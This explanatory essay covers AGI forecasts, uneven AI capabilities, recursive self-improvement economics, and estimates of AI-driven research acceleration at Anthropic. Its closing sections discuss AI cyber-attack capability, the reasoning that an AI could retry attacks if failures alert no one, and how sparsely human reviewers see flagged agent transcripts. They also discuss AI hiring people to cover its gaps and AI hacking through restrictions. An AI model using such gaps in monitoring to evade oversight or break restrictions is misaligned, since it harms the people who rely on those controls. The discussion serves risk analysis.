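Metaculus, a forecasting platform open to anyone, also asks two questions, one more demanding than the other. "Weakly general" AI must be a single system that can pass a conversation test, solve language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and play an old Atari game. "General" AI must, among other things, pass a long, adversarial conversation test and assemble a complicated model car. The Metaculus dates below are from late October 2026.

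| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | September 2027 |
| Superforecasters | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2028 |
| Experts | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus | General AI | November 2030 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, on the institute's definition | 2047 |
| Experts | AGI, on the institute's definition | 2050 |

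The same experts estimated a 20-year gap between strong performance in one domain and strong performance in nearly all office work. Even 2050 makes their view look earlier than it is, because they were estimating when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true. Without it, the chance by 2050 is only about 40%, and it passes 50% in the later 2050s.

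Definitions don't explain all the disagreement. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, or about 2028 or 2029. He defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is hardly an easier test than the institute's. He and the institute's experts must therefore disagree about how fast the slowest abilities will improve, or about how closely they will follow the rest.

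Other forecasts don't define what would count as success. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, examines the predictions in the latest State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last of its nine predictions is "AGI 2027", which Lee complains has no definition. The report grades its own predictions a year later and requires every condition of a prediction to hold. Of last year's ten, it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check, so whoever grades it will have to choose, after the event, between an average across abilities and a floor for each one.

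Scenarios can have too many conditions. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects to a question in which panellists chose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, because even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. Each scenario also covers several kinds of ability. If AI were at the rapid level in mathematics but below the slow level in robotics, none of the scenarios would describe it well.

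### When one domain arrives early

In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts in the field gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025, so both groups had badly underestimated its progress in mathematics. Progress in software has also surprised forecasters. In spring 2026, the institute's experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but an Anthropic model was credited with 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

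The opposite mistake is to assume that when one ability arrives early, the rest will soon follow. In July 2023, a few months after GPT-4 came out, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than they had in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The question was still open after that date passed. Language ability had improved enormously, but the question requires one system to do several different things, and a forecaster impressed by the language could easily give the other abilities too little thought.

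The website AI Forecast Ledger (2026) graded five well-known predictions, and only the one that AI would win an Olympiad medal came true. Three of the four failed predictions involved a whole job or every ability at once: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about careful forecasters.

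Todd (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He finds that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what the company heads promised in six months usually took six to 18. The two records are compatible if forecasters tend to predict that AI will gain measurable skills too late and do whole jobs too early, although five graded predictions are too few to establish the second tendency. 80,000 Hours reviews five groups of forecasters in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and considers none of them especially reliable.

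Forecasts have moved earlier again since the summer. In June 2026 the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was June 2028, and by October it had moved more than nine months earlier. In late November, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind raised his odds of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. This came amid a run of results in mathematics and physics, including a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude. Mathematics was already AI's strongest domain, so the proof should bring a floor date forward only to the extent that whatever improved the mathematics also improves the weak domains.

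Some forecasters avoid the problem by predicting a narrower event. The AI Futures Project previously forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so good that its developer would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original model relied on METR's coding horizons to estimate that date. Coding data are a sensible basis for a forecast about coding, which depends much less on progress in other domains.

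The project's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), has a broader scope. It defines a superhuman AI researcher roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In November all the forecasters expected this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. In August the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI caused most of the increase.

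Research takes more than programming, so the forecast date for an AI researcher depends on whichever necessary skill arrives last. An AI that codes brilliantly but chooses poor experiments wouldn't qualify. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. He distinguishes it from an AI that can do every digital task.

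## Whether one strong ability is enough: self-improvement and danger

An AI that outdoes every human researcher in 2027 might still be unable to do many other digital jobs. Some people think this unevenness wouldn't last, because a system good enough at AI research could work on its own weaknesses until none mattered.

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the classic version of this argument in 1965. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes his claim that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people in all intellectual activities, so his machine was already strong in every one of them before the explosion began.

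Later versions of the argument require fewer abilities. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a single capacity could be enough if it is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with still more, and if other capacities rise with it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "superpowers", including hacking, social manipulation and the ability to improve one's own intelligence. He thinks an AI that started with only the last of these could use it to acquire the others.

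For an uneven AI, the argument goes roughly as follows:

- P1. An AI will become better than people at AI research while it is still weak in other domains.
- P2. Each generation will use this ability to build a successor that is better at AI research, and the gains won't shrink.
- P3. Better AI research will also strengthen the weak abilities.
- Conclusion. The AI's successors will become uniformly strong.

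### Which abilities AI research needs

AI research involves several jobs, rather than the single ability assumed in P1. Researchers write code, run experiments, interpret the results and decide which ideas to test next. If AI does one of these jobs badly, people have to keep doing it, and that job can become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of AI that lacks "taste", or good judgment about what is worth trying.

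*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes two case studies that fit this worry. AI agents did the engineering needed to answer the research questions behind two papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results. This suggests that a system can carry out research without being able to produce results that researchers accept. However, two cases can't show how often this happens, and the study came out before GPT-6 Astra.

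But many weaknesses don't matter for AI research. Training a language model doesn't require judging whether a car fits between two parked ones, so Astra's trouble with everyday scenes may hardly slow it down. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that engineering is the main bottleneck in machine-learning research. If so, an AI that codes brilliantly but has mediocre ideas could speed up research a lot if people supplied the ideas. It wouldn't satisfy P1, but it might come close enough to make the rest of the argument worth taking seriously.

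### When improvement feeds on itself

P2 is the premise that economists can state most exactly. Cunningham and colleagues start with algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a company needs less computing power to train a model to a given level. Higher efficiency changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it produces a better AI that can help find it.

They measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. With staff and computing power held fixed, progress speeds up by itself if

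d + s × k > 1

- d is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate at which researchers find improvements.
- k is the effect of efficiency on the AI's capabilities.
- s is the effect of the AI's capabilities on the rate at which researchers find improvements.

In the invented example below, d is 0.4 and k is 0.6. Only s, the AI's usefulness for research, changes.

| Effect of AI on research (s) | d + s × k | Growth rate of efficiency after efficiency has risen tenfold |
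|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | Half the original rate |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | The original rate |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | Twice the original rate |

AI helps to improve AI in all three rows, but progress still slows down in the top row, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if an AI did all the research, each improvement could be harder to discover than the last. Estimates for industries from agriculture to semiconductors put the direct effect d well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research effort.

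Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration. They calculate that this would happen if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports about their own work suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to about 2.4 times the original productivity and 15% to about four times. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough but has been getting stronger and could pass the threshold soon. Since the 9% is based on self-reports, the real figure could be quite different.

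Computing power is another possible limit. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a cleverer AI will have to wait for the same chips as a less clever one. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* replies that some improvements, such as tricks for getting more out of an existing model, depend mainly on smart people thinking. Morris and colleagues add that an AI could make better use of the chips by scheduling experiments and optimising low-level code. If agents cut the computing power each experiment needs by 30%, a company could run 43% more experiments on the same hardware. These replies weaken the objection, but neither helps with an idea that researchers can test only in a very large training run.

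The speed of self-improvement also depends on how long each gain takes to speed up research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model, in which improvement also gets harder as capability advances. Suppose each round of improvement makes research 1.5 times as productive. After a year, research would be 2.25 times as productive with six-month rounds and about 130 times as productive with one-month rounds. So even if P2 is true, the explosion could be slow enough for people to respond.

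### Measurements at Anthropic

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems have become integral to research at leading companies, and that some observers see this as evidence that full automation is coming. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. By its own count, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In over 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

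Anthropic built this index from about 15,000 tasks compiled from a sample of its internal records, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so Anthropic was using its own models to assess its own work.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't imply a dramatic speed-up. If the figure measured working time, and Claude did its share instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller because supervision takes time.

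Anthropic has also estimated the speed-up directly. According to its public risk report in August, AI had sped up the company's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read both versions and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public wording was defensible, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speed-up.

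In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier report, Anthropic's February risk report, for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. One reason was that a survey of how staff used the model had too small a sample and questions too coarse to show much.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, but that the result depends a lot on how the benchmarks are analysed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also give estimates from Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports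 that accompany its models. The table collects these figures, which don't all measure quite the same thing.

| Estimate | Who produced it | Speed-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | At least 1.5 times | thezvi |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 1.7 times | Infobae |
| Private risk report, August 2026 | Anthropic | Just below 2 times | Brinsa |
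| Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's data | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Infobae |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | METR | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | METR | 1.4 times | Lorica |
| Staff members' guesses about their own productivity | Anthropic employees, in informal polls | About 12 times | Infobae |

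METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that without AI it would have risen to 1.2 times the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But compute was still growing, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' condition holds it fixed, so a doubled pace doesn't show that progress can sustain its own acceleration.

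Readers also have to take the estimate partly on trust, because METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it would give other developers a road map for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much. thezvi concedes that outsiders who look only at released models can still argue that the trend hasn't changed much apart from one jump.

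METR considers the polls very weak evidence, but the gap between 12 times and two times is still informative. Some of the gap is probably exaggeration, though if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only about twice as fast. The remaining work seems to be largely directing and checking agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that in some teams, reading everything Claude produces in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week.

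More output isn't the same as more progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. By then, human code review had become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes measures that would help distinguish output from progress, such as how researchers divide their time and how much of a company's research spending goes to capital instead of labour.

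It is uncertain whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in this conclusion, Infobae reports. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

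### From better research to fewer weaknesses

None of these measurements tests P3, the premise that matters most for an uneven AI. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which AI already does best. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising the code that trains models, from the broad ones that most work requires. An AI could keep improving at the narrow kind, and so speed up its own development, while improving much less at the broad kind.

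Better research would help with many weaknesses, though. It might find an architecture that reads images better, a way for models to keep what they learn, or a cheaper way to generate practice data. If a research AI's successors couldn't read clocks, it would presumably fix that quickly if asked.

A weakness that comes from slow feedback would take longer to fix. Suppose a model needs 20 rounds of experience, one after another, to learn business strategy, and each round takes two years, for a total of 40 years. If better algorithms let it learn ten times as much from each round, it needs only two rounds, but they still take four years. Research can reduce the number of rounds, but it wouldn't make customers or courts react faster. Running many businesses at once would help only with lessons that don't depend on earlier ones.

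P3 is therefore likely to hold for some weak abilities soon after an AI becomes good at research, and for others only years later. Forecasters could test P3 by checking whether scores in neglected domains rise faster when research speeds up. Guo and colleagues' visual test doesn't show such an acceleration so far, since Gemini 4 Argon scored only about two points more than Astra. But neither is an Anthropic model, and nobody outside Anthropic has tested its unreleased models on everyday scenes.

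### Dangerous in one domain

A system can do serious harm without being strong at everything. Morris and colleagues point out that companies, in their safety frameworks, look for high levels of particular capabilities, such as cyber attack and help with biological or nuclear weapons. A model can reach one of these levels while it is still weak at many other things.

In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public and claimed that the model would "reshape cybersecurity", according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra, which misjudges nearly half of the everyday scenes it is shown, was its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in its framework. OpenAI's 2025 version of the framework reserved that level for systems that could,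 for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

Both are companies' assessments of their own products, and a frightening claim can also serve as advertising. But some evidence comes from outside the tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several high-profile hacks carried out by AI agents earlier in the year.

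Morris and colleagues suggest that uneven abilities raise the risk of accidents and misuse but lower the risk of autonomous loss of control. They describe a "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman skill in a narrow domain but lacks the common sense to use it safely. For example, it might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. Loss of control is less likely, they suggest, because a system with large gaps in its abilities can't carry out a complicated plan without people to fill them.

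Morris and colleagues call for research to test these hypotheses. An invented example shows how both could be true of one system. Suppose an attack has five parts, each requiring a different ability, and an AI has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of the first four but only a 20% chance at the fifth. Alone, it succeeds about 16% of the time. If a human accomplice does the fifth part and has a 95% chance of succeeding, the attack works about 77% of the time, so the AI's weakness protects people much less from someone using it than from the AI acting alone.

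Even a 16% chance of success isn't reassuring if the AI can keep trying, since ten independent attempts would give it an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether it can keep trying depends largely on whether a failed attempt alerts anyone. It might not, if the weak ability only makes the attack fail without exposing it.

Morris and colleagues expect dangerously strong abilities to become more likely as a model's weakest abilities improve, since complex attacks combine reasoning, programming and knowledge of the target. A model with more even abilities may then cause fewer accidents through poor judgment but be more capable of planning independently. This makes the jaggedness index a poor warning sign by itself. Two models could have the same index even if one is persuasive and careless with facts, while the other is skilled at cyber attack and easy to talk out of its safeguards.

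### Relying on an AI's weaknesses

Gaps in an AI's abilities may keep it dependent on people, but people can count on those gaps for protection only if they know what the system can't do. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on which harness ARC Prize used, so a weakness in one test may come more from the set-up than from the model. The public also can't test the newest systems. METR's assessment drew on three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Plans based on the flaws of released models may therefore not fit the newest ones.

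Known weaknesses can disappear within months, as the one on ARC-AGI-3 did, and companies have good reason to fix gaps that annoy customers. Some gaps would also be bad to preserve, because an AI that doesn't understand its situation is more likely to cause an accident.

The weakness of the Go programs is the best counterexample, since it survived repeated attempts to remove it. If advanced systems keep such flaws, people might exploit them in self-defence. But Wang and colleagues needed a frozen copy of KataGo to find the flaw. People facing a hostile AI might have no copy to practise on, and little reason to think that a trick from an older system would still work.

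An AI can also make up for a weakness, without repairing it, by using other systems or people. A model that is poor at images can call one that is good at them, and an AI without hands can pay people, as Luna did when it hired staff for its shop. Dividing work between an AI and people raises the chance of success for attackers as well as employers. But copies of one model tend to have the same weaknesses, as Claudius and its AI manager did, so a thousand copies may make up for fewer of them than a single different system would.

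An AI's need for human help protects people only if the helpers notice what they are helping with. Judging by Anthropic's own figures, that is hard at scale. Raj reports that Anthropic had around 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any given time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer.

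Deliberate restrictions on an AI are a better safeguard than weaknesses in its abilities. A system's owners know which restrictions they have imposed and can test them, and the restrictions can stay in place when the next model is more capable. Claudius, for example, would still have had no access to payments however good it became at handling money. The main threat to these restrictions is an AI that is good at breaking into computers, which is one of the abilities AI has developed early.
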